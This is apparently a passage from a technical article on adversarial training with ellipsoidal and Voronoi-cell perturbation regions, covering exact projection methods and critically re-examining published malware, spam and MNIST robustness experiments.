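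The half-axes can also be set to the distances to the decision boundary in several perpendicular directions, but the resulting ellipsoid crosses the boundary even when the boundary is flat. The two-feature classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD has a score of 0.40 at (0.50, 0.50), and the score falls by 3 per unit of the first feature and by 4 per unit of the second. The distances to the boundary along the axes are therefore 0.133 and 0.10. An ellipse with these half-axes contains a point where the score has fallen by 0.40√2 = 0.57, more than the 0.40 needed to reach the boundary. With d features that affect the score linearly, the half-axes have to shrink by a factor of √d to keep the ellipsoid on the correct side. The distances also depend on the current model, so training would have to update them, and they would be shortest where the model most needs to improve.

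### The exact projection

After a gradient step, the perturbation v may lie outside the ellipsoid. Its exact projection is the solution of

minimize ½‖δ − v‖₂² subject to δᵀMδ ≤ ε².

If v is already inside, nothing changes. Otherwise the solution lies on the surface. Adding the constraint with a multiplier λ/2 and setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ − v + λMδ = 0, and therefore

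δ = (I + λM)⁻¹v.

Only the number λ is unknown. In the coordinate system of the eigenvectors, where M has eigenvalues mᵢ and v has coordinates vᵢ, the surface condition is

h(λ) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ² / (1 + λmᵢ)² − ε² = 0.

This function is positive at λ = 0 when v lies outside the ellipsoid, falls steadily as λ grows, and approaches −ε², so it has exactly one positive root. The root is at most ‖v‖₂²/(4ε²), because (1 + λmᵢ)² is never smaller than 4λmᵢ. Bisection can therefore start from a known interval and halve it until λ is precise enough. Pérez and colleagues use this method, and since their M is diagonal, it needs no matrix multiplication or inversion. A full matrix requires an eigendecomposition, which can be done once before training if all examples share the matrix, but must be done for each example if their matrices differ.

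Take M = diag(0.25, 4), ε = 1 and v = (2, 1). The ellipse has half-axes 2 and 0.5, and v lies outside because 0.25 · 2² + 4 · 1² = 5. The condition for λ is

1/(1 + 0.25λ)² + 4/(1 + 4λ)² = 1.

The left side is 1.23 at λ = 0.5 and 0.96 at λ = 0.75, so the root lies between them, at about 0.70. The projected perturbation is (2/1.175, 1/3.81), or about (1.70, 0.26). Projection shortens the second coordinate by 74% but the first by only 15%, because the ellipse is narrower in the second direction.

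Erdemir and colleagues use a different formula, which they also call a projection. If ‖Ωδ‖₂ exceeds ε, they multiply the whole perturbation by ε/‖Ωδ‖₂. In the example, this divides (2, 1) by √5 and gives (0.89, 0.45). This point is also on the ellipse, but it is 1.24 from v, compared with 0.80 for the exact projection.

### What rescaling does to the attack

The difference matters because it changes where the attack ends up. Close to x, the loss is approximately linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by gᵀδ, where g is the gradient. The perturbation in the ellipsoid that raises a linear loss most is

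δ* = εM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

and the increase is ε√(gᵀM⁻¹g). To see this, write u = Ωδ, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ε and the increase into (Ω⁻ᵀg)ᵀu. The best u points along Ω⁻ᵀg, and converting it back to δ gives the formula. The factor M⁻¹ turns the gradient towards the long axes, where the attacker has more room.

Suppose g = (2, 1) and the attack starts at δ = 0 with a step size of 1, so its first step leads to v = (2, 1). The best perturbation is (1.98, 0.06), which raises the loss by 4.03. Exact projection gives an increase of 3.67 after the first step. After the second, it reaches (1.97, 0.08), where the increase is 4.03 after rounding. Rescaling gives an increase of 2.24, or 55% of the maximum. Further steps do not help because each one adds another multiple of (2, 1), and rescaling returns the perturbation to (0.89, 0.45).

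The same thing happens from other starting points. With a linear loss, repeated rescaling shrinks the part of δ perpendicular to the gradient towards zero, so the attack converges to the point where a line from the centre in the gradient's direction leaves the ellipsoid. This point does not maximise the loss unless the gradient lies along one of the ellipsoid's axes. In a test, such an attack makes a model appear more robust than it is. In training, it leaves out the perturbations that most distinguish the ellipsoid from a ball, because Ω affects how far the attack goes but hardly affects its direction. A neural network's gradient changes during the attack, so the effect is less clear-cut, but the attack still has no step that turns it towards the long axes.

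Whitening avoids the problem without a search for λ. It replaces x with z = Ωx, which turns the region into an ordinary ball of radius ε, so ℓ2 PGD applies unchanged. In the original features, this means stepping along M⁻¹g and then rescaling. Rescaling is therefore a correct way to return to the region if the steps use M⁻¹g, but Erdemir and colleagues rescale after steps along the ordinary gradient. In the example, whitened PGD reaches (1.98, 0.06) in its first step if that step is long enough to leave the region.

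### Random starts, feature limits and thin axes

To start at a random point in an ellipsoid, PGD can draw z uniformly from the unit ball and begin at δ = εΩ⁻¹z, which is uniformly distributed in the ellipsoid. Pérez and colleagues found that using more starts made PGD much stronger. Against ArcFace, the most robust of their three face recognition models, ten iterations from one start left an accuracy of 94.1%, while ten iterations from each of ten starts left 84.5%. They also adapted FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack, by measuring lengths with M. It found an adversarial face inside the region for only 3 of 5,000 people, far fewer than PGD did, so an attack that works well for balls may be weak when adapted to ellipsoids.

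Features often have limits of their own, such as the valid pixel range or a minimum age. If M is diagonal, clipping a feature to its limits keeps the perturbation in the ellipsoid but may not give the nearest permitted point. In the example with v = (2, 1), suppose the first feature can rise by at most 1. Projecting and then clipping gives (1, 0.26), but the nearest permitted point is (1, 0.43), because clipping the first feature leaves more room for the second. The search for λ can account for these limits by clipping every coordinate vᵢ/(1 + λmᵢ) before evaluating the surface condition.

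With correlated features, clipping can move a perturbation out of the ellipsoid. For the loan data, a perturbation that raises both features by one standard deviation has a Mahalanobis length of 1.11. If the repayment period is already at its maximum, clipping cancels its increase and the length rises to 1.27. The attack can use Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between clipping and projecting onto the ellipsoid to find the nearest point that satisfies both constraints. Rescaling the result towards zero then removes any small remaining violation, since δ = 0 satisfies both constraints.

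An ellipsoid cannot capture some dependencies between features. A table of social media accounts may contain the number of followers, the number of accounts followed and the ratio of the two, and a realistic perturbation must keep the ratio correct. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) studies attacks under such nonlinear constraints. It looks for a single perturbation that fools a classifier on most inputs, and notes that an earlier method of this type could handle only linear constraints.

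A covariance matrix can also have eigenvalues at or near zero, for instance when a feature is constant, two features are almost identical, or there are more features than examples. The corresponding axes are extremely short, and computing Σ⁻¹ becomes unreliable. Two standardized features with a correlation of 0.999 give an ellipse 45 times as long as it is wide. Adding a constant τ to the diagonal, so that M = (Σ + τI)⁻¹, limits both problems. With τ = 0.1, the ratio of length to width falls to 4.6.

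The choice of τ fixes a numerical problem, but it also depends on what the attacker can do. If two features always move together in the training data, a network may react strongly to inputs that break this pattern. A very thin ellipsoid excludes such inputs from training. That is reasonable if the attacker cannot change the features separately, but otherwise it leaves the model unprotected against these inputs.

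### Training experiments

Erdemir and colleagues compared ellipsoids with a ball on four classification tasks, using the same type of four-layer fully connected network for each. They trained with ℓ2 PGD, using the rescaling formula for the ellipsoids. They perturbed only examples of the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as malware or spammers, and left 10% of these unperturbed to protect clean accuracy. For testing, they used attacks from other work.

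- Windows malware: the EMBER dataset has 2,381 features per file and 600,000 labelled training files. The attacks add bytes to a malicious file without affecting what it does. The mask allows perturbations only in the three groups of features that these additions change.
- PDF malware: this dataset has 110,841 files with 135 features. The attack, EvadeML, adds, removes and swaps objects in a file.
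- Credit risk: the German credit data contain 1,000 applications, 300 of them labelled as bad risks. The attack, LowProFool, tries to make 155 bad applications look good through changes that an expert would not notice.
- Spam: the data describe 41,354 Twitter accounts with 31 features. The attack uses a simple local approximation of the model to decide which features to change.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model still detected, and its figures come from the main paper and Erdemir and colleagues' supplement. "Average length" is the average ℓ2 length of the training perturbations, and "covariance" means the inverse covariance of the target class.

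| Task | Average length | Ordinary training | Ball | Covariance | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73.0 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 95.8 |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1 | 87.4 | 92.9 | – |
| Credit risk | 1 | 60.0 | 70.6 | 71.0 | – |
| Spam | 0.3 | 17.5 | 58.3 | 67.9 | – |
| Spam | 1 | 17.5 | 87.3 | 92.5 | – |

The PDF result is the clearest gain for the covariance matrix. Compared with the ball, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.6% to 7.1%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 97.64% to 97.83%. An average length of 1 was the best setting for both methods, so the difference does not come from a poorly chosen radius for the ball. But the paper gives only one figure per method, with no measure of variation between training runs.

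For Windows malware, the covariance matrix adds little once each method uses its best radius. The ball detected at most 90.2% of attacks, at an average length of 18, and the covariance ellipsoid at most 90.9%, at a length of 11. The reported variation is 0.7 percentage points for the ball and 0.3 for the ellipsoid. The mask detected 95.8%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Knowing which features the attack could change therefore helped much more than knowing how the features vary together. A defender who does not know the attack in advance would not know which features it could change.

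Adversarial training did not help against every attack on Windows malware. Adding a section of zeros to the file fooled the ordinary network in 35 of 1,000 cases. At an average length of 18, it fooled the ball-trained network in about 52 and the network trained with the target-class covariance in about 53. Most of the overall improvement came from resistance to files that a greedy algorithm had altered until the ordinary network accepted them.

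The credit experiment provides little evidence either way. A difference of 0.4 percentage points corresponds to less than one of the 155 attacked applications. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 69.7%, and approving every applicant would be correct for 70% of the whole dataset.

In the spam experiment, the covariance ellipsoid usually did better than the ball. At an average length of 0.7, however, the ball detected 89.6% of attacks and the ellipsoid 89.1%, although the paper describes the non-uniform regions as better throughout. The highest detection rates were 89.6% for the ball and 93.3% for an ellipsoid based on the covariance of all training data. That ellipsoid had a clean accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 91.1% for the ball at its best setting.

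### How far the comparison can be trusted

Erdemir and colleagues chose ε for every method so that the average ℓ2 length of the training perturbations was about equal. Some adjustment is necessary because the scale of Ω is arbitrary, but regions matched this way can still differ in volume and maximum length. For example, an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 0.5 has the same area as a disc of radius 1. If gradients point in all directions equally often, the ellipse's worst-case perturbations for a linear loss have an average length of about 1.8, compared with 1 for the disc. Matching the average length would shrink the ellipse to about 57% of its size in every direction. With rescaled perturbations, the average is about 0.9, so matching would enlarge the ellipse. The result of the comparison therefore depends partly on how the attack returns perturbations to the region.

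Unusually long perturbations explain only part of the ellipsoid's advantage on the spam data. Erdemir and colleagues tested this by training another model that applied the ellipsoid's constraint and then the ball's, so that every perturbation also lay within the ball. When training perturbations averaged 0.3 in length, the ball-trained model detected 30.5% of ordinary ℓ2 PGD attacks of radius 0.5, the model with both constraints 47.9% and the ellipsoid model 61.8%. The advantage almost disappeared when the average length was 0.5, with all three models detecting between 88.0% and 89.5% of attacks.

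The attacks are a more serious limitation. The greedy attack on Windows malware generated its files against an ordinary network, a decision-tree model and one ball-trained network, and the test used those same files against every defence. The altered PDF malware files came with a published dataset. These tests measure whether existing attacks transfer to a new model, and an attacker who adapts to that model could do better.

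The covariance ellipsoid also had a large advantage when the spam model was tested against several standard attacks with default settings. At an average training length of 1.5, the detection rate under DeepFool was 98.4% for the ellipsoid and 64.5% for the ball. But DeepFool has no fixed radius and normally continues until the label changes, so the 98.4% rate more likely means that the attack failed to run properly than that the model withstands large perturbations. The published tests include neither AutoAttack nor an attack that projects exactly onto the ellipsoid.

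All four tasks use tabular data, and the networks treat integer features as continuous. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, cites a 2023 paper on non-uniform perturbations for discrete tables. Training a large image classifier on ellipsoids would be a different test, because pixel covariance gives little information about which changes preserve the content of a particular photograph.

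Some papers use ellipsoids for purposes other than training. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses one to choose the direction of an attack step, avoiding directions in which the attack's two aims, misclassification and stealth, conflict. Its perturbation region is still an ℓ∞ ball. Erdemir and colleagues also adapt robustness certificates to ellipsoids. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) shapes the random noise used for such certificates, either for a whole dataset or for a single input.

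### Theory for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the effect of the region's shape can be calculated, and the shape that performs better differs from the covariance ellipsoid. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) analyses Gaussian data labelled by a noisy linear rule, in the limit where the number of features d and the number of examples n both go to infinity at a fixed ratio α = n/d. One matrix describes the region used in training, and another describes the region available to the attacker. Both correspond to M⁻¹ here, so large entries mean long axes.

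Training a linear classifier with weights θ requires no inner attack, because the formula for the best step gives the effect of the worst perturbation directly. That perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by ε√(θᵀM⁻¹θ), apart from a scaling factor, so training can subtract this amount from every score. Tanner and colleagues reduce the remaining problem, predicting the trained classifier's test error, to a system of eight equations, whose solutions agreed well with simulations using 1,000 features.

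They divide the robust error into the clean error and a boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until the attacker perturbs them. If all features have the same variance and the same exposure to attack, the benefit of adversarial training disappears as the amount of data per feature grows, and its errors approach those of ordinary training. The shape of the region matters when some features are more robust than others.

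Tanner and colleagues consider a case with two blocks of equally useful features, one robust and one not, and an attacker who is equally strong in all directions. Extending the training region along the non-robust features reduces the boundary error but increases the clean error. According to their analysis, this helps overall if the attack is weak enough. A uniform region also performs well. The robust features have larger margins, so the same perturbation affects them less, and a uniform region therefore already protects the non-robust features most. In tests on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, they found two choices effective: the uniform region, and a region with matrix entries inversely proportional to the eigenvalues of the data.

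This second region has its longest axes in the directions where the data vary least, the opposite of the Mahalanobis region. Different assumptions about the attacker can explain much of the disagreement. An attacker who can change every feature equally will exploit directions in which the data vary little, because a small change there is large relative to that variation. A covariance ellipsoid assumes that attackers must produce realistic combinations of features, which prevents them from using those directions. This explanation does not cover the spam experiment, where the covariance ellipsoid also did better against attacks from an ordinary ball. Those gains came from a nonlinear network and a rescaled training attack, neither of which appears in the theory.

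The theory also identifies directions in which a model can be defended without losing accuracy. If the attack concentrates on features unrelated to the label, training with a sufficiently large region of the same shape removes the boundary error. If it concentrates on features that determine the label, more protection eventually reduces accuracy, and the best ε has to be chosen using validation data. The correlation and Shapley weights extend the region along these label-determining features. They may still be right when attackers change predictive features, but the radius then has to be chosen more carefully.

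*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to the penalty on large weights. The usual penalty, the sum of the squared weights, treats all features alike. For perturbations with δᵀMδ ≤ ε², the paper recommends a penalty proportional to θᵀM⁻¹θ, which matches the damage the worst perturbation can do. With M = diag(0.25, 4), this is 4θ₁² + 0.25θ₂², so a weight on the feature with the long axis is penalized 16 times as heavily as an equal weight on the other. In simulations with 1,000 features, this penalty gave the lowest robust error of those compared, and its advantage grew with ε. Replacing a ball with an ellipsoid is therefore a reason to consider changing the weight penalty too, although the paper leaves the penalty's effect in nonlinear models to future work.

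## Defining a Voronoi-cell region and projecting onto it

An ellipsoid is symmetric around its example, so it extends as far towards a neighbouring class as away from it. A Voronoi cell can be short on one side and long on the other, because its shape depends on where the other training examples lie. For a training set X and a norm ‖·‖, the cell of an example x is

Vor(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖x + δ − z‖ for every other z in X}.

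Khoury and Hadfield-Menell train on each example's Voronoi cell instead of a ball of radius ε. The cell is smaller when the example's neighbours are closer.

### The cell as an intersection of half-spaces

In the ℓ2 norm, each neighbour z contributes one linear constraint. Squaring both sides of the condition and expanding the right side gives

‖δ‖² ≤ ‖δ‖² − 2⟨δ, z − x⟩ + ‖z − x‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term ‖δ‖² cancels, which leaves

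⟨δ, z − x⟩ ≤ ‖z − x‖²/2.

The points that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat wall. The wall is perpendicular to the line from x to z and crosses it at the midpoint. With n training examples, the cell is the intersection of n − 1 half-spaces, although many of the walls may lie too far away to touch it.

Suppose x = (0, 0) has two neighbours, z₁ = (2, 0) and z₂ = (2, 2). The first gives the constraint 2δ₁ ≤ 2, or δ₁ ≤ 1, and the second gives 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≤ 4, or δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 2. These boundaries meet at (1, 1), and the cell is unbounded to the left and downwards, where there are no neighbours. A cell is bounded only if x lies strictly inside the convex hull of its neighbours, the smallest convex set that contains them.

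A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Half-spaces and their intersections are convex, so every ℓ2 cell is convex. Each point outside the cell therefore has exactly one nearest point in the cell, and projected gradient descent works as it does for a ball.

### Cells in other norms

The cancellation of ‖δ‖² is special to the ℓ2 norm. *Polyhedral combinatorics of bisectors* (2023) studies norms whose unit ball has flat faces, such as ℓ∞, and explains that the points equidistant from two examples do not always form a hyperplane under these norms. For x = (0, 0) and z = (2, 1), the points (1, 1) and (2, −1) are in the ℓ∞ cell of x because each is as far from x as from z. Their midpoint (1.5, 0) is outside the cell because it is at distance 1.5 from x and only 1 from z. The cell is therefore not convex, and a point outside it can have several nearest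 points in the cell.

The ℓ∞ norm also produces ties over whole areas. For x = (0, 0) and z = (2, 0), the points (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 3) are at distance 3 from both examples, as are all nearby points at the same height. *On the computation of zone and double zone diagrams* (2012) calls such a set of equidistant points "fat" and notes that two points in the plane are enough to produce one. *Topological properties of sets represented by an inequality involving distances* (2013) rules out fat sets for separated examples in uniformly convex norms, which include ℓ2 but not ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

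Khoury and Hadfield-Menell list as an advantage that the interiors of cells from different classes never intersect. This is false in the ℓ∞ norm, because the points equidistant from two training examples can fill a region with nonempty interior. For example, some edge pixels are black in every MNIST training image. If one of them turns white, the altered image is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from every training image, whatever its other pixels are. An image of a seven with such a pixel turned white therefore belongs to the ℓ∞ cell of every training image of a three.

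An attack that measures perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm can still use ℓ2 cells. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) keep the flat ℓ2 walls and find the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches a given cell. This is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle.

### The exact projection onto an ℓ2 cell

Suppose a gradient step in the two-neighbour example leads to v = (3, 1.5), which violates both constraints. To project onto a single wall ⟨δ, a⟩ ≤ b, one subtracts the excess along a:

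v − ((⟨v, a⟩ − b)/‖a‖²) a.

For the first wall this gives (1, 1.5). These coordinates add up to 2.5, which is 0.5 too much for the second wall, and projecting onto that wall gives (0.75, 1.25). This point satisfies both constraints, but it is 2.26 from v. The nearest point in the cell is the corner (1, 1), at a distance of 2.06. Starting with the second wall instead gives (1, 0.25), at a distance of 2.36.

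The successive corrections miss the nearest point because the second one moves the point away from the first wall. It leaves the first coordinate at 0.75, although that coordinate could be as large as 1. Vestini and Kempf (2025), in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, explain that repeatedly projecting onto one set after another always converges to a point in the intersection, but not necessarily the nearest one.

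The exact projection solves a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimize ½‖δ − v‖₂² subject to ⟨δ, zᵢ − x⟩ ≤ ‖zᵢ − x‖²/2 for every neighbour zᵢ.

Dykstra's algorithm projects onto the cell using only projections onto single walls. It stores the last correction made at each wall and adds it back before projecting onto that wall again. In the example, the first correction at the first wall was (2, 0). In the second cycle, the algorithm adds (2, 0) to (0.75, 1.25) to get (2.75, 1.25), then projects this point onto the first wall, reaching (1, 1.25). It then adds back the second wall's correction, (0.25, 0.25), and projects onto that wall.

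| Cycle | After the first wall | After the second wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | (0.75, 1.25) |
| 2 | (1, 1.25) | (0.875, 1.125) |
| 3 | (1, 1.125) | (0.938, 1.063) |

The distance to (1, 1) halves with every cycle. But Dykstra's algorithm can also stall, repeating the same points from one cycle to the next while only the stored corrections change. Vestini and Kempf show this for a square and a line in the plane, where the algorithm stalls until cycle 16. For flat walls they derive a formula for the length of the stall, and in this example their modified algorithm skips 14 cycles in one update. An attack that allows only a few cycles per step should guard against stalls, because the result may be no closer to the projection than v was.

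The result may also violate a constraint slightly after finitely many cycles. Shortening the perturbation fixes this, as it does for the ellipsoid. The valid pixel range can be included in the algorithm as another convex set with its own stored correction.

A second way to solve the program works with one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per wall. The solution has the form

δ = v − Σᵢ λᵢ(zᵢ − x),

and a multiplier is above zero only if the projected point lies on the corresponding wall. In the example, λ₁ = 0.75 and λ₂ = 0.25, and (3, 1.5) − 0.75 · (2, 0) − 0.25 · (2, 2) = (1, 1). Coordinate ascent changes one multiplier at a time. Tibshirani (2017), in *Dykstra's Algorithm, ADMM, and Coordinate Descent*, proves that coordinate descent for a family of regression problems is exactly equivalent to Dykstra's algorithm on the dual problem, the version written in terms of multipliers. The same correspondence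 holds here, since each projection onto a wall in the table changes one λᵢ.

Wang and colleagues choose the multiplier with the largest gradient at each step instead of going through them in order. They use the same projection for a different purpose, to measure how far a test input is from the cells of another class. On MNIST, a program had 7,613 multipliers on average, but only about 50 were above zero in the solution, which is why the greedy order is fast. On a tenth of the MNIST training data, it was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for one program with 6,000 examples.

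Even with a fast solver, projection adds a lot of computation to training. With ten attack steps per image, 100 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images require up to 60 million projections. At a hundredth of a second each, these would take about a week if run one after another. Computing the cells explicitly in advance is infeasible because the time for a full Voronoi diagram grows as n to the power d/2, and d/2 is 1,536 for CIFAR-10.

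### The procedure in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the quadratic program but not a training run that uses it. Their procedure simplifies the cell in two ways and avoids projection.

They first drop all constraints from examples of the same class, reasoning that there is no benefit in keeping an attack away from points that should have the same label. The resulting other-class cell contains every point at least as close to x as to any example of a different class. Unlike Voronoi cells, the other-class cells of two examples with the same label usually overlap. On PLANES, their name for the dataset of two parallel squares, neighbouring training examples are 1.41 apart along the grid, so a full Voronoi cell extends 0.71 from x in that direction. If the grids on the two squares line up, the other-class cell extends 2.12 from x, past the next example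 of the same class.

Together, the other-class cells of a class cover exactly the same points as its Voronoi cells. Training therefore requires the same label at each point, but several examples can now reach the same point, including in the difficult areas near another class. In the ℓ2 norm, the cells of different classes still meet only at their boundaries, because any point in both the cell of x and the cell of a differently labelled example y must be equidistant from x and y.

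The second simplification is to use only the m = 10 nearest examples from each other class, which leaves 90 constraints when there are ten classes. Omitting constraints can only enlarge a region. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) make this point about a similar shortcut in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*. In the two-neighbour example, using only z₁ would put (1, 2) in the region of x, although that point is 2.24 from x and 1 from z₂. The model would then be trained to predict the label of x at a point inside the cell of z₂, so the shortcut can bring back the conflicts that Voronoi cells were meant to avoid.

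A program can detect such points exactly by finding the training example nearest to the perturbed input x + δ. Only examples within 2‖δ‖₂ of x can be closer to x + δ than x is, so the search can ignore the rest. Without that limit, checking one CIFAR-10 image requires searching 45,000 images of other classes, 500 times as many as with it.

Finding the 90 neighbours takes little computation by comparison. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell repeat the search at every training iteration, but the neighbours of an unaltered image never change, so a program could find them once and store them. For CIFAR-10, this means comparing 1.25 billion pairs of images, or about 3.8 trillion multiplications in the ℓ2 norm, which is a small computation for a modern graphics processor. Checking 90 walls during an attack takes about 280,000 multiplications per step and image, far fewer than a pass through a typical image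 network. Random crops and flips, which are common in CIFAR-10 training, alter x itself, so a stored list would be inexact.

### Stopping instead of projecting

The attack starts at x and takes repeated gradient steps, stopping before any step that would violate a constraint. Training then uses the last point inside the region. The check needs only distances, so it works in any norm, whether or not the cell is convex, but the attack is weaker than one that uses projection.

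In the two-neighbour example, suppose the loss is linear with gradient (2, 1) and each step adds (0.6, 0.3). The second step would reach (1.2, 0.6), beyond the first wall, so the attack stops at (0.6, 0.3) with a loss increase of 1.5. The largest increase within the cell is 3, at the corner (1, 1). Shorter steps could take the attack up to the wall at (1, 0.5), for an increase of 2.5. To reach the corner, the attack would have to slide along the wall, which is possible with projection but not with the stopping rule.

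If the first step crosses a wall, as it may when x has a close neighbour, the attack returns x itself and the network trains on the unaltered image. The rule therefore behaves like a per-example radius that drops to zero when a neighbour is too close for the step size. A simple improvement would be to shorten the last step so that it ends on the wall. For flat walls, the fraction of the step to keep is the smallest value of (b − ⟨δ, a⟩)/⟨s, a⟩ over all walls that the step s approaches, where a = z − x and b = ‖a‖²/2. In the example this fraction is 0.67, which takes the attack to (1, 0.5) without a solver.

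With ℓ∞ cells, by contrast, the rule may never stop the attack. Suppose each step changes every pixel by α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. After k steps, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ length of at most kα. If one pixel is black in x and in all 90 neighbours, and every step has brightened it, its value is now kα. The perturbed image is then at least kα from every neighbour, so no constraint is violated. MNIST images have many black pixels in common, so this could happen often. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do not specify which norm they used for the MNIST cells, or the number and size of the steps. If they used ℓ∞, the number and size of the steps may have limited the perturbations more than the cells did.

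### Training results

To compare models over a range of radii, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the normalized area under the curve, or NAUC:

NAUC = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max acc(ε) dε,

where acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at radius ε, and ε_max is the largest radius tested. It is the average accuracy over all radii from 0 to ε_max. The averages for ball-based training on PLANES given earlier, 0.94 and 0.87, are NAUC values.

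| Dataset and ball-trained model | Ball | Voronoi constraints |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, ball of radius 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, ball of radius 0.4, 150 epochs | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained model from Mądry and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On PLANES, Voronoi constraints raised the average by 0.05 in both cases. The values are means over 20 training runs. Robustness fell by 0.07 between codimension 10 and codimension 500 with either method, so the constraints did not reduce the effect of codimension that motivated them. PLANES also suits the constraints unusually well, because if the grids on the two squares line up, the cell walls between the classes form the plane exactly halfway between the squares, which is the most robust boundary possible. The Voronoi cells of real data are not guaranteed to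 produce such a boundary.

The MNIST result is the most striking. The Voronoi model was about as robust as the ball-trained model from Mądry and colleagues up to ε = 0.3, the radius used to train the ball-trained model. At ε = 0.4, the Voronoi model's accuracy was 76.3%, while the ball-trained model's fell to 2.6%. But the ball-trained model was trained only on perturbations up to 0.3, so a model trained on a larger ball would be a fairer comparison.

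Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also made this comparison. Training with ε = 0.4 for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, gave much lower accuracy than the pretrained model at radii up to 0.3. After 150 epochs, the model did better between 0.3 and 0.4 and somewhat worse below 0.3, and its accuracy still dropped sharply beyond 0.4. Its NAUC was 0.76, so a larger fixed radius and longer training account for 0.09 of the 0.14 by which the Voronoi model beat the original one. The remaining 0.05 is the better estimate of the Voronoi constraints' contribution, but it comes from comparing individual models, without measuring variation between runs.

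NAUC favours models trained on large regions when ε_max is large. For example, one model might have 95% accuracy up to a radius of 0.3 and none beyond, while another has 80% up to 0.4 and none beyond. The first model scores higher with ε_max = 0.3 (0.95 against 0.80), but the second scores higher with ε_max = 0.5 (0.64 against 0.57). The choice of ε_max matters for MNIST because perturbations within a radius of 0.4 can change the true label of most digits. A model can therefore earn part of its score by keeping a label at radii where the correct label can change.

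On CIFAR-10, the NAUC values were equal, but the Voronoi model was less accurate on unperturbed images and more accurate under large perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present this as a known trade-off. The results give no evidence that the cells fit photographs better than a ball does, since a larger ball also tends to lower clean accuracy and increase robustness at larger radii.

### Weak attacks in the tests

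The tests used two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The reported accuracy at each radius is the lower of the accuracies under the two attacks. Under AutoAttack's rule, an image would count as correct only if the model classified it correctly under both attacks. That accuracy would be lower still if each attack caused errors on some images that the other did not.

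FGSM and BIM follow the gradient of the loss, as the training attack does, and this is a particular concern with the stopping rule. Training can lower its loss by making the network robust, or by changing the gradients so that they lead straight to the nearest cell wall, where the attack ends early. These gradients would also misdirect FGSM and BIM. An attack that doesn't use gradients, or one that starts from random points, could distinguish the two cases.

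Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or tested the models with AutoAttack, which came out a year later. Adversarially trained models usually lose only a few points under AutoAttack, so the MNIST result could change little. Until someone runs that test, 76.3% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is unclear how tight the bound is.

### What a perfect fit would look like

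Voronoi cells fill the whole space, so a network that gave every point in a cell the label of that cell's training example would agree everywhere with the nearest-neighbour classifier. The training objective is therefore only as good as that classifier.

*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) supports this target. It proves that the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier resists every ℓ2 perturbation of its training examples up to half the distance between the classes, and that this guarantee extends to test images as the number of training examples grows without limit. By contrast, a network trained with a leading adversarial training method could still be fooled by tiny perturbations of its own training images.

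With the amount of data available, the nearest-neighbour classifier makes many mistakes. Wang and colleagues measured a clean error of 3.41% on MNIST, compared with 1.07% for an ordinary convolutional network, and 23.47% compared with 9.36% on Fashion-MNIST. They say its clean error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is too high for a useful comparison. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, its error on MNIST was much lower than the ordinary network's, at 27.06% compared with 81.68%. On Fashion-MNIST, the errors were close, at 78.25% and 81.85%.

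Wang and colleagues compute the robustness of the nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST exactly. Its accuracy is 73% at a radius of 0.1, so it can be at most 73% at 0.4. The Voronoi-trained network scored 76.3% at 0.4. If its cells were ℓ2 cells, it did better than a perfect fit to its training regions would have. Either the network generalized from the cells in a more useful way than the nearest-neighbour rule does, or the FGSM and BIM attacks missed many adversarial examples.

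For photographs, the main difficulty is that pixel distance is a poor guide to content. Each wall of the cell lies halfway between two images, but the correct label need not change there. Suppose the nearest image of another class to a bird x is a deer z. A blend of 51% bird and 49% deer always lies in the bird's other-class cell, because no image of another class can be closer to the blend than x is. Training therefore requires the network to classify this blend as a bird. A blend of 49% bird and 51% deer is closer to z, so it lies outside the cell. Measuring distance between another network's features might place the walls better, but the walls would then no longer be flat in pixel space, and the half-space formula would not apply.

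### Mislabelled neighbours and open directions

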